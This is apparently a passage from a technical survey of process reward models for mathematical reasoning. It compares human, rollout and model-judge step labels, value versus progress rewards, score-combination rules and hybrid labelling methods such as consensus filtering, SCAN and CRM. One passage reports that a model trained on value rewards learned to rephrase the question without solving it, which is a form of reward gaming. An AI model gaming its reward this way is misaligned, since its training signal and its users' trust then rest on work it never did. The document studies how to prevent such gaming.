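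People may be less suggestible than these models, but a correct final answer can tempt them to overlook errors too. Yeadon and colleagues had access to the answers when they labeled solutions, and they acknowledge that their labels may miss subtle errors in solutions with correct final answers. They also found that 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

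Annotators may also get help from a model. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), they receive model-written assessments of each proof, including predictions of the first error, with instructions not to trust them by default. Pandit and colleagues let annotators use language models as aids. This help makes difficult proofs more manageable, but the resulting labels are not fully independent of the kind of system they are supposed to test.

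### Cost and difficulty

Expert labels for difficult proofs take a long time to produce. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, to label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. An average solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, for a total of over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, labeling a dataset the size of PRM800K would take about 215,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person. The labels in PRM800K were much quicker to produce because the problems were easier, but current models now make few mistakes on such problems.

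According to *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), labelling long solutions costs even more in specialized fields such as law and medicine, so researchers there often use language models to label the steps. To test how much the errors this adds matter, the paper randomly flipped some of the labels in PRM800K and trained graders on the result. Graders that directly output a score for each step were highly sensitive to the noise, while graders that first wrote out an assessment were more robust. Unlike these random flips, human mistakes are likely to cluster on the subtle errors that a grader most needs to learn.

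A bigger budget wouldn't fix every difficulty with human labeling. Zheng and colleagues suggest that some of the solutions they discarded were too hard for their annotators to label, even with reference solutions. Annotators wouldn't have reference solutions for unsolved research problems.

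## Should a step be graded on validity or on its chance of success?

Human labels mostly measure validity, while rollout labels measure value, the chance of success. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared graders trained on each. The rollout-trained grader was slightly better at picking right answers, and the human-trained grader was much better at finding errors, so the better target depends on what the grader is for. For guiding a search or training a model, a third option is to grade each step by how much it changes the value.

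### The Qwen comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained every grader from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and varied the training data. They made rollout labels with eight completions per step. They also had a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the same solutions and judge each step. For human labels, they used PRM800K.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | First-error F1 |
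|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (MATH-SHEPHERD data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge (same Qwen solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Best-of-8 accuracy is an average over seven test sets. The F1 scores come from ProcessBench and combine how often the grader finds the first error in a flawed solution with how often it accepts an error-free one.

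The best-of-8 differences are too small to rank the label sources. The better rollout-trained grader scored 1.0 point higher than the human-trained one, and more than two-thirds of that gap came from one test set, Minerva Math. On the other six sets, its average lead was under 0.4 points. Taking the most common of the eight answers, without a grader, scored 66.2, higher than all four graders.

The differences on ProcessBench are much larger, and the human-trained grader led overall despite having the least training data. Its lead was widest on hard problems. On OlympiadBench it passed 87% of the sound solutions and found 36% of the first errors, while the better rollout-trained grader passed only 41% and found 13%. Rollouts often fail after valid steps in hard problems, so that rollout-trained grader had probably learned to reject valid steps. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, where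 rollouts are more reliable, it scored 74.0 and the human-trained grader scored 68.2.

Some of the lead of the grader trained on human labels may come from shared labelling conventions, since people marked the first errors in both PRM800K and ProcessBench. The solutions in PRM800K also differ from the ones the Qwen team generated. The comparison between rollouts and the model judge is less confounded because both labelled the same solutions, and their ranking also reverses between the two tests.

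### What best-of-N leaves out

Best-of-N can penalize a validity grader for detecting invalid steps, which is what it is supposed to do, because the test counts any solution with the right final answer as a success. Suppose a model writes eight solutions and the only one with the right answer gets there by cancelling digits. A grader that detects the error will pick another solution and lose the point, while a grader that misses it may get the point. Detecting invalid steps still helps with most wrong answers, since those solutions usually contain an error too.

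Zhang and colleagues tested graders for this ability by checking how often each one located the error in the 521 flawed successes in ProcessBench. PRMs from other developers averaged between 10% and 28% across the four problem sets. The Qwen team's released PRMs, which were trained on solutions where rollouts and a model judge agreed, averaged 54% and 58%. These averages give the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, which inflates some graders' scores. Skywork's 7B PRM, for example, averaged 28% but found only 13% of the errors in Omni-MATH.

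Best-of-N scores can reveal little about how well a grader locates errors. In the same test, the grader trained on MATH-SHEPHERD data located 3.8% of the errors in solutions that had flawed steps but correct answers, and the one trained on PRM800K located 38.2%, yet their best-of-8 scores differed by 0.6 points. At a larger scale, the Qwen team's 72B ORM and 72B PRM scored 68.9 and 69.3 on best-of-8, but their first-error F1 scores were 38.9 and 78.3.

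A grader can do well on both tests. The smaller of the released PRMs scored 67.6 on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, higher on each than any of the four graders in the table. So the reversal means only that a good best-of-N score is weak evidence that a grader can find errors, not that finding errors gets in the way of picking answers.

Zhang and colleagues also found that four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's 7B model, gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, and the lowest step score has the most influence on a solution's total when that total is the product or minimum of the step scores. These graders were therefore scoring solutions largely by their answers, as an ORM does. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers optimizing graders for best-of-N. The labels probably contribute too, because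 a rollout label on the last step depends only on whether the answer is right.

### Combining step scores

Best-of-N needs one score per solution, so developers must choose a rule for combining the step scores. The right rule depends on what the step scores measure.

Suppose p_t is the probability that step t is valid, given that all earlier steps are. Then the chain rule of probability gives

P(every step is valid) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T,

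where T is the number of steps. Multiplying is therefore the natural rule for a validity grader. A grader called CRM, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes, uses the chain rule in training as well, to connect the first invalid step to the final outcome.

Values don't combine in this way, because each one already estimates the chance that the whole solution succeeds. A later value takes account of everything an earlier one did, plus the steps since. Multiplying them would keep penalizing a solution for early doubts that it has since resolved. The last value is the best informed, so it should be the score. These invented scores show what happens when the rule and the grader don't match:

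| Grader and solution | Step scores | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value: difficult start, right answer | 0.30, 0.50, 0.90, 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Value: easy start, late slip | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Validity: all steps sound | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Validity: error in step 2 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

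With the value grader, the solution with the slip ranks higher by both the product of the step scores and the lowest score, and only ranking by the last score selects the right answer. With the validity grader, ranking by the last score selects the solution with the error, because that solution's final step is valid on its own.

Experiments support this. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score worked much better than using the product or minimum of the step scores for rollout-trained graders, but worse for graders trained on human or model judgements. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports the same pattern for PRM800K and Math-Shepherd. The Qwen comparison multiplied the scores for every grader, so it probably understated how well rollout-trained graders can pick answers.

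*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also reports that using only the last score worked best for a grader trained on soft rollout labels. This makes a PRM work like an ORM in practice, yet the PRM still beat an ordinary ORM. The paper suggests this is because learning to score every prefix gives the grader a better internal representation of solutions, even if the earlier scores go unused.

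Multiplying step scores slightly favours solutions with fewer steps, even when the grader judges validity, as Lightman and colleagues noted. If every step scores 0.98, ten steps multiply to 0.82 and twenty to 0.67. A solution can therefore score higher by leaving out a step that the argument needs. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested this by deleting a step from one of 32 candidate solutions, rescoring it and putting it back among the candidates. Zheng compared the product with the geometric mean, which removes the effect of length by taking the T-th root of the product for a solution with T steps. Across seven graders and two test sets, the edited solution changed the grader's choice an average of 9.6 percentage points more often under the product. For Qwen's 7B grader, the gap was only one or two points, which could be chance.

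The choice between these two rules barely affects final-answer accuracy. On 500 unedited MATH problems, Qwen's grader picked a right answer 372 times with the product and 369 times with the geometric mean, although it chose different solutions under the two rules for 216 of the problems. In 149 of those cases both solutions had the right answer, so best-of-N accuracy can't show which one was better argued.

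### Measuring progress

The argument for validity assumes that a grader should find errors. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, instead want a grader to help a model reach more right answers. They point out that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. If so, penalizing every invalid step could make the model worse at solving problems.

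There is some evidence that value labels serve this goal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, had graders choose from 16 solutions to each training problem and then trained a model on the chosen ones. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 30.1% with a grader trained on soft labels, 32.0% with hard labels and 32.8% with the researchers' own labels. When the outcome is simply right or wrong, their label for a prefix with value V reduces to

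(1/η) × ln(1 + V(e^η − 1)).

This is close to the soft label when η is small and approaches the hard label as η grows. It always increases with V, so it ranks prefixes in the same order as value. The gain came from rescaling value, not from new evidence about validity.

Setlur and colleagues argue that value is still not quite the right target, because it mixes the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it. They propose to reward the advantage of the step, which they also call progress:

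A(step) = V(prefix with the step) − V(prefix without it).

Suppose the problem is to find a positive whole number x for which x³ + x = 130, and a model solves it 40% of the time. The success rates in this example are invented.

| First step | Valid? | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | Yes | 0.40 | 0 |
| Factor the left side: x(x² + 1) = 130 | Yes | 0.65 | +0.25 |
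| Rearrange: x is the cube root of 130 − x | Yes | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| State that x = 4 | No | 0.70 | +0.30 |

The restatement is valid but makes no progress, so it earns no credit. The rearrangement is also valid, but it loses credit because this model tends to get stuck after it. The claim that x = 4 is false, since 4³ + 4 is only 68, but it earns the most credit because the model usually checks it, sees that 68 is too small and tries 5. A validity grader would reject the false claim and pass the other three steps.

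Advantages are useful in beam search, which samples several next steps for each partial solution and keeps only the highest-scoring results at each stage. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising prefix, and another raises it by 0.20 from a less promising one. Ranking by value keeps the first step, because its prefix was so promising, and discards the second. Setlur and colleagues therefore add the advantage to the value when scoring steps, rather than using the advantage alone.

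Progress rewards have a limitation that follows from simple algebra. When the advantages in a solution are added together, the intermediate values cancel:

A_1 + A_2 + … + A_T = V(finished solution) − V(problem).

A finished solution has a value of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the example, the step credits therefore add up to +0.60 in every solution with a right answer and −0.40 in every solution with a wrong one. Progress rewards can move blame from the valid steps of a failed solution to the step that ruined it. But a solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid step still receives as much total credit as a sound solution to the same problem. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 would receive as much credit as dividing the numerator and denominator by 16.

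### Whose progress counts?

Value, and therefore progress, depends on which model continues the solution. Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a different model, which they call the prover, instead of the model in training. They show that adding the advantages of the model in training as an extra reward leaves the update unchanged, because standard reinforcement learning already uses these advantages implicitly when it rewards the final answer.

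A prover that is too weak or too strong has the same problem as a badly matched completer: its success rate barely changes from step to step, so the advantages are close to zero. One way to get a prover of intermediate strength is to give the original model K attempts and count a success if any attempt is right. If the model's value after a step is V, the prover's value is

1 − (1 − V)^K.

This is also the formula for the chance of a positive hard label. The effect of K is easy to see with two steps whose values for the original model are 0.10 and 0.30:

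| Prover | Value after step A | Value after step B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four attempts make the difference between the steps clearer, but 32 almost remove it. In beam search with a 2-billion-parameter model, Setlur and colleagues likewise found that K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. A prover can even be weaker than the model it helps. A 9-billion-parameter prover was more useful to a 27-billion-parameter model than the larger model was as its own prover.

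"Rewarding Progress" tests graders called process advantage verifiers, which are trained to predict a prover's advantages, using Google's Gemma 2 models on MATH. Beam search with these graders was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, adding the graders' scores to the final-answer reward raised accuracy by more than 6% and made training 5 to 6 times as sample-efficient. Earlier attempts to use automatically labelled PRMs as rewards had gained only 1% to 2% over ORMs.

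Setlur and colleagues attribute much of the gain to exploration. Unlike an outcome reward, a progress reward reinforces the helpful steps in a failed solution, so the model keeps trying promising openings. With beam search and a budget of 16 or 32 candidates, the trained model solved problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. All these results are based on final answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning became more valid or less.

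### VinePPO

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses advantages without training a grader. It estimates the value of each prefix with rollouts instead of PPO's second model, the value network. For every step in a training solution, the current model completes the solution nine times from the prefix before the step and nine times from the prefix after it. The difference between the two success rates is the step's advantage, and every token in the step receives it.

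This doesn't contradict the finding that a model's own advantages add nothing as an extra reward. Kazemnejad and colleagues use those advantages to replace a poor estimate inside the ordinary update. Training still aims for more right answers, and the reward still comes only from the answer check, but the algorithm divides that reward among the steps more accurately.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether the value network could identify the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same prefix. They estimated the true value of each step with 256 completions. For most of training, the network did little better than chance, while rollouts identified the best step far more reliably.

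Better estimates led to faster learning, even though rollouts made each update slower. The researchers compared how long VinePPO took to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

| Model | Fewer updates | Less time overall |
|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

VinePPO also ended with higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both MATH and GSM8K. At the same training accuracy, it was more accurate on new problems. Kazemnejad and colleagues take this as a sign that precise credit assignment helps a model generalize.

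In one of their examples, a solution finds the vertex of a parabola in eight valid steps. Graded on chance of success, the two steps that complete the square score +0.2 and +0.5, and the other six score zero because they don't change the model's chances. A validity grader would pass all eight without showing which ones improved those chances. Most steps in the MATH solutions had advantages close to zero.

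In another example, the problem gives f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and asks for g(4). The model tries to find f(4), although it needs the x for which f(x) = 4. That step gets an advantage of −0.6. The later steps get zero, even though they include a false calculation, because the solution was already bound to fail. Here the negative advantage falls on the first error, which is much the same as how a human annotator would grade it.

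Validity and chance of success give different grades on a third problem, which is to write (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction. The model correctly rewrites 2 as 14/7 and gets an advantage of −0.3, then correctly adds the fractions and gets +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues comment that neither step is really wrong or insightful. Some of the difference may be sampling noise, since with nine completions per prefix, the standard deviation of an advantage can be as high as 0.24. Such errors average out over many solutions, but a single advantage is a poor basis for telling a student that a line is wrong.

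### The theory of progress rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that any model's advantages can serve as an ideal step reward, in the sense that a policy that maximizes them also maximizes the final-answer reward. This is because the intermediate values cancel when a solution's advantages are added up, so the total equals the final outcome minus the value of the problem, which is the same for every solution.

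Setlur and colleagues also proved that using value as the reward can lead training to the wrong policy. Suppose a prover solves a problem 90% of the time. Restating the question leaves the value at 0.9, so ten restatements earn a total of 9, while a correct two-step solution can earn at most 2. If the reward is the advantage, which measures the change in value, the restatements earn nothing. When they used a strong prover's values as rewards in practice, the model learned to rephrase the question without solving it.

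The theorem concerns which policy is best once training has succeeded, and it assumes that the estimated advantages are accurate enough. It therefore need not conflict with the evidence that provers must be neither too weak nor too strong. If nearly all advantages are close to zero, small errors in the estimates can obscure the differences between steps.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's main theorem challenges step labels more broadly. It states that learning from total rewards needs only moderately more data than learning from step rewards, provided the data covers the situations a policy will encounter. They conclude that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms. This conclusion is less secure for language models. The theorem doesn't require the data to cover whole solutions, a much stronger condition, because it treats different solutions as passing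 through shared states. In text generation, each state contains all the text so far, so the two conditions become essentially the same, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge when discussing one training algorithm.

The framework also defines the outcome as the sum of the step rewards. A solution that reaches the correct answer through invalid steps therefore has the same total as one whose steps are all valid, so the theorem can't show that validity labels are unnecessary for teaching valid reasoning.

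### Choosing a target

If a user only needs a right answer, value is the right target, and the last score or an ORM is enough. For search and reinforcement learning, progress is more useful than value because it gives credit for improving a weak position. Later methods apply this idea to larger units. According to *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), Segment Policy Optimization uses rollouts to give each segment of a solution its own advantage, and the paper's own method, CARL, does something similar for models that call outside tools. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that most training methods still assign the same signal to every token, as GRPO does.

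Progress is harder to measure when a model acts on the world instead of writing mathematics. *AgentPRM* (2025) defines similar rewards for agents, called promise and progress. Each rollout has to start from exactly the same situation, though. Feeding the text back in is enough for a written solution, but as Zhang points out in the survey of credit assignment, it doesn't restore a web page or database that the agent has already changed.

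Validity is the better target when someone will rely on the reasoning itself, as in a proof, a tutor's feedback or a calculation that an engineer will reuse with different numbers. Unlike the other targets, it also doesn't require an answer key.

Grading steps on validity may also improve final answers, though Setlur and colleagues' argument might suggest otherwise. *PRIME* (2026) reports that adding a model's check of the reasoning to the final-answer reward raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 43.2% to 47.1% for one with 14 billion. The paper's explanation is that rewarding answers alone encourages lucky guesses. Progress rewards can't discourage those, because a correct guess raises the chance of success to 100%.

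## How do hybrid labels resolve the conflict?

Rollouts measure a step's value, and the labels they produce can mark valid steps as invalid or invalid steps as valid. A language model judge can assess validity directly by reading the steps, but it also makes mistakes. Many developers therefore combine signals, and their methods differ most in how they handle disagreements. A developer can discard the disputed solution, overrule one signal, choose a label in between, or use an equation to tie the step scores to the final answer.

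The earlier solution from Xie and colleagues illustrates the differences. It mistakes 481 for a prime when adding the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The steps below follow theirs, but the rollout results are invented and assume a completer that solves the problem half the time when starting from the beginning.

| Step | Verdict of an accurate judge | Successful completions | Hard label |
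|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 10101 = 3 × 3367 | Valid | 5 of 8 | 1 |
| 2. 3367 ÷ 7 = 481 | Valid | 6 of 8 | 1 |
| 3. The prime factors are 3, 7 and 481 | First error | 2 of 8 | 1 |
| 4. The smallest is 3 and the largest is 481 | – | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| 5. The sum is 484 | – | 0 of 8 | 0 |

In fact 481 is 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. Two of the completions sampled after step 3 correct the mistake and reach 40. The rollouts therefore put the first error at step 4, while the judge puts it at step 3.

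### Discarding disputed solutions

Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen researchers who compared rollout, judge and human labels, call their method consensus filtering. They keep a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is, or that there isn't one. They would discard the 10101 solution, even though the judge was right about it.

Agreement is informative because two sources with unrelated weaknesses seldom make the same mistake. Suppose rollouts locate the error correctly in 50% of flawed solutions and a judge does so in 60%, and that wrong guesses are spread evenly over five other steps. The two sources then agree on the right step in 30% of the solutions and on the same wrong step in 4% (0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 5), so about 88% of the labels they agree on are correct.

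The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions in the Qwen comparison. A grader trained on these found first errors much better than one trained on the rollout labels for the full set, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Filtering saves training time but not labelling time, because it needs both kinds of label for every solution. At this scale, a developer could have trained on the judge's labels alone and got much the same result.

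The evidence for the filter is stronger at a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues labelled 3 million solutions and kept 1.5 million, and the 7B grader they released has a first-error F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores 61.2 when it has to find the errors itself. The grader did better than the judge that helped label its data, with a tenth of the parameters, which suggests that the rollouts added something. The amount of data probably mattered too. Ding and colleagues filtered ordinary rollout labels with a different judge, QwQ-32B, and a grader trained on 100,000 of the resulting solutions reached 52.5.

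Hard and soft labels produced similar graders before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues point out that a soft label below 1 makes a valid step look doubtful. Once a judge has also approved a step, a success rate of only three in eight completions reflects the completer's ability more than the step's validity.

The filter's drawback is that it removes the disputed solutions, where a step's value and validity differ. These include errors that a completer can recover from and valid steps in problems that are too hard for it. A grader trained only on the remaining solutions gets few examples of either.

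Hybrid labels work worst for flawed successes, which are solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When a solution cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, nearly all completions succeed, so the rollouts reveal no error. The filter then discards the solution if the judge flags the flaw, and keeps it with a label of sound if the judge misses it. The solution could enter the data with the right label only if all eight completions from some step failed even though the original solution succeeded from there, which is rare.

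Even so, when tested on ProcessBench's Omni-MATH solutions that reach the correct answer despite a flawed step, the released 7B grader located the first error in 56% of them, compared with 28% for the grader trained on PRM800K. It must have learned to recognize most of these errors from solutions with wrong answers. But ProcessBench isn't a good test of what the filter loses, because it also leaves out the solutions on which its experts couldn't agree.

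### Overruling the rollouts

Xie and colleagues keep the disputed solution but change how its successful completions are counted. A judge reads each one and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If it does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. In the 10101 solution, both successful completions after step 3 depend on noticing that 481 isn't prime. The count for step 3 therefore falls from two to zero and its hard label changes from 1 to 0, which correctly marks step 3 as the first error.

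Spotting a correction is easier for a judge than grading the mathematics, because a correction is usually visible in the text ("wait, 481 is 13 × 37"). A small model seems to be enough, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did about as well as a model twice its size. But the judge looks only for explicit corrections, so a completion that writes the right factors without comment could still count as a success.

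With the completer that Xie and colleagues used for their training data, the check raised agreement with human labels from 66.5% to 69.3%. The trained grader improved much more, with its first-error F1 rising from 30.4 to 44.3. This may be because the check mainly changes labels at or just after an error, and ProcessBench tests whether a grader can find the first error.

The check can only remove successes, so it does nothing for a valid step after which every completion fails. For those steps, the researchers let the grader revise its own training labels. If y is the current label and r is the trained grader's score for the step, then

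new label = r if |r − y| > δ, and y otherwise.

Retraining the grader three times, with δ set to 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.1, raised F1 from 44.3 to 57.4. The first round of correction had used a judge, but these rounds use no new evidence about the steps. These rounds work only to the extent that the grader has learned patterns that hold across many solutions and can use them to spot labels that don't fit.

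The researchers justify the rule by arguing that few wrong labels remain after the check, so a strong disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label than from a bad score. But the labels still differ from human ones on about three steps in ten, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. The rule can also make a correct label wrong. After the first stage, their grader gave step 3 of the 10101 solution a score of 0.43. If that solution had been in the training data with the step's corrected label of 0, the rule would have replaced the 0 with 0.43 because the gap exceeds 0.3.

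In this case the final grader still ended up with a lower score for the step, 0.36. It also gave 0.89 to a valid conversion from base 3 that the grader trained on plain rollout labels had scored 0.40. The wider results are less clear about whether valid steps benefited. These are the figures for OlympiadBench:

| Training labels | First errors found | Sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollouts | 12.6% | 60.1% |
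| After the check for corrections | 22.5% | 61.2% |
| After the grader's revisions | 35.8% | 60.5% |

The revisions were meant to keep valid steps from being marked wrong, but the grader rejected sound Olympiad solutions about as often as before. Nearly all of the improvement came from finding more errors. Omni-MATH was a partial exception: the share of sound solutions accepted rose from 56% to 62%.

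### Softening the labels near an error

SCAN, the method that Ding and colleagues propose, doesn't need a judge. It compares the completer's success rate after a step with its success rate s on the whole problem. If c of K completions succeed after a step, SCAN labels the step as follows:

- **Up to two steps before the predicted error, and at the error itself:** min((c / K) / s, 1).
- **Earlier steps:** 1.

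The predicted error is the first step from which every completion fails. It often falls slightly after the actual error, so SCAN doesn't assume that the steps just before it are correct. Dividing by s, the completer's success rate on the problem, is meant to remove the effect of the completer's ability. If a completer solves a problem 30% of the time and still succeeds 30% of the time after a given step, that step hasn't lowered its chance of success and gets a label of 1.

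In the 10101 solution, s is 0.5 and the predicted error is step 4. Step 1 is three steps earlier, so it gets a 1. Step 2 gets 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, which the formula caps at 1. Step 3 gets 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, so SCAN has replaced its incorrect label with an undecided one. Step 4 gets 0.

This outcome depends on how often the completer solves the problem from the beginning. If that rate had been 0.25, step 3's label would have been 0.25 / 0.25 = 1, and the correction would have hidden the error. A label falls below 1 only if the success rate drops below its starting point, so useful early steps can hide a later mistake. Ding and colleagues reduce this risk by using only problems that the completer solves often enough.

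A valid step can also score too low. Suppose the valid rearrangement and the false claim that x = 4, from the earlier problem about x³ + x = 130, came just before a predicted error. SCAN would divide their success rates by the model's starting rate of 40%, which gives the rearrangement 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.63 and the false claim 1.

SCAN saves computation by running rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. If a problem has a high s, SCAN labels every step of its right-answer solutions as correct. On easy problems these labels are mostly accurate, but they also mark faulty steps as correct when the final answer is right. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that these errors go undetected.

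SCAN's best grader, trained on 197,000 solutions, has a first-error F1 of 59.1. The reported rise from 19.9 is relative to the untrained base model when asked to find errors. In the Qwen comparison, the same base model reached 28.9 when trained on MATH-SHEPHERD's rollout labels and 56.5 when trained on PRM800K's human labels, so SCAN did slightly better than human labels overall. It was also much stricter on the hard problems in OlympiadBench, where it found 44% of first errors, compared with 36% for the grader trained on PRM800K, but accepted only 48% of sound solutions, compared with 87%. In a small check of 60 errors, it caught 15 of 20 miscalculations but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

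The gain may not transfer to other completers. When Jia and colleagues applied SCAN's procedure to MATH-SHEPHERD's problems with an older completer, the resulting grader scored 29.1, compared with 27.8 for an ordinary rollout-trained grader in the same experiment. So a good part of the 59.1 probably comes from the choice of completer and problems, and less from the formula.

### Tying the steps to the outcome

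An equation can connect the step scores to a verdict on the whole solution, so that training on the final answer also trains the step scores. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call their version Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). For each step t, the grader estimates h_t, the probability that this step puts the solution into a "wrong state", given that no earlier step has done so. By the chain rule, the probability that a solution of T steps avoids a wrong state is

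S = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_T).

If the answer is right, training raises S by minimizing −log S. If the answer is wrong, training lowers S, and it also teaches the grader to single out the first error, step z, by minimizing

−log[h_z × (1 − h_1) × … × (1 − h_(z−1))].

When the grader is used for reinforcement learning, the reward for a step is log(1 − h_t), so the rewards in a solution add up to log S.

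The equation doesn't determine where the error is. CRM takes z from MATH-SHEPHERD's rollout labels, which would put the error in the 10101 solution at step 4. Training would then raise h_4 and tend to lower h_3, the score that should go up. The outcome can't correct this, because S is low whenever any h value is high.

An experiment by Zhang, Shan and colleagues shows how much CRM depends on these step labels. In best-of-128 selection on MATH problems, CRM picked a correct answer 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary PRM trained on the same data. Without the first-error labels, CRM's accuracy fell to 38.2%, below the 44.8% from taking the most common answer. This version also got worse as the number of candidates grew, which suggests that more wrong solutions were getting high scores. Restoring a tenth of the labels raised accuracy to 47.6%.

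Jia and colleagues manage without step labels. As described earlier, their grader estimates p_t, the probability that the first t steps contain an error. Its verdict on the solution is a weighted average of these estimates:

verdict = w_1 p_1 + … + w_T p_T, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) / (e^(p_1/α) + … + e^(p_T/α)).

The weights favour the most suspicious prefixes, and the constant α controls how strongly. For a wrong answer, training pushes the verdict towards 1. These are the verdicts that three possible graders would give on the 10101 solution:

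| Grader's estimates for steps 1 to 5 | Highest estimate only | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the error: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.80 |
| Objects only at the end: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Objects to everything: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only the highest estimate counts, training doesn't favor a grader that finds the error over one that responds only to the final answer. With α = 1, training strongly favors the grader that finds the error, but a grader that marks every step wrong does even better. Solutions with right answers prevent this, because they contain the same valid opening steps, and marking those steps wrong there is penalized. Jia and colleagues prove that the accurate grader is best if α is small enough and no valid prefix is too overrepresented in failed solutions. In practice, a very small α makes the grader learn from one prefix at a time,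 so they have to compromise on its value.

The choice of α = 1 came from testing different values on the MATH part of ProcessBench, so the method got a little help from human step labels. The 7B grader has a first-error F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for a grader trained on rollout labels for the same solutions. Training on final answers alone therefore made the grader better at locating errors than training on rollout labels did.

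Both methods assume that a solution with a right answer contains no error. When this is false, the training signal is worst where the grader is most accurate. In a right-answer solution, CRM's loss for each step is −log(1 − h_t), where h_t is the step's error score, and the slope of the loss is 1/(1 − h_t). If the grader correctly flags an invalid step with h_t = 0.9, the slope is 10, so training pushes that score down about ten times as hard as it does for an ordinary step with h_t = 0.05, where the slope is about 1. The weights in the other method have a similar effect, because they give the most influence to the prefixes the grader rates least likely to be correct.

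If 98 of every 100 solutions that cancel the sixes in 16/64 have the right answer, CRM's loss is lowest when h for that step is only a few percent. This low value is reasonable for Zhang, Shan and colleagues, who define a wrong state as one from which the right answer can't be reached. Jia and colleagues want to detect invalid steps, so for them it is a failure, which they list among their method's limitations.

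They also avoided the problem in an experiment with solutions from PRM800K, marking each one wrong if annotators had found an error anywhere in it and hiding the error's location. With α = 0.2, a grader trained on these marks came close to one trained on every step label. Lightman and colleagues had found a substantial gap between whole-solution marks and step labels, but their grader had no equation linking its step scores to the verdict. The new result suggests that a grader can learn to locate errors without step labels if the whole-solution marks reflect validity, which an answer check can't guarantee.

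### Errors that judges and rollouts share

Any scheme that relies on agreement between signals is weaker if those signals tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier calculation, both sources were wrong on 20% of the flawed solutions but chose the same wrong step in only a fifth of those cases. If they did so in half of them, the filter would keep wrong labels for 10% of the flawed solutions instead of 4%, and only 75% of the surviving labels would be correct.

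The judge and the completer can both approve a wrong step for different reasons. Suppose the task is to find only the smallest prime factor of 10101, and a solution includes the false claim that 481 is prime. Completions from that step would nearly always succeed, because the answer, 3, doesn't depend on the claim. If the judge mistook 481 for a prime, both signals would approve the step, and the solution would enter the training data as sound.

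Models with similar training can also make the same errors. In the Qwen experiments, the solutions, the completions and the judge's verdicts all came from Qwen models, which may accept the same bad arguments. A judge from another developer would probably help but wouldn't remove the risk, because IMProofBench's graders saw different models take the same invalid shortcut.

A wrong answer key can corrupt both signals at once if the judge is given the key. Every correct completion counts as a failure, so the rollouts locate the error at the first step. Yeadon and colleagues found that a wrong reference answer often led models to reject sound solutions, though the models usually marked a middle step as the error. Consensus filtering would discard many of these cases because the two signals locate the error at different steps.

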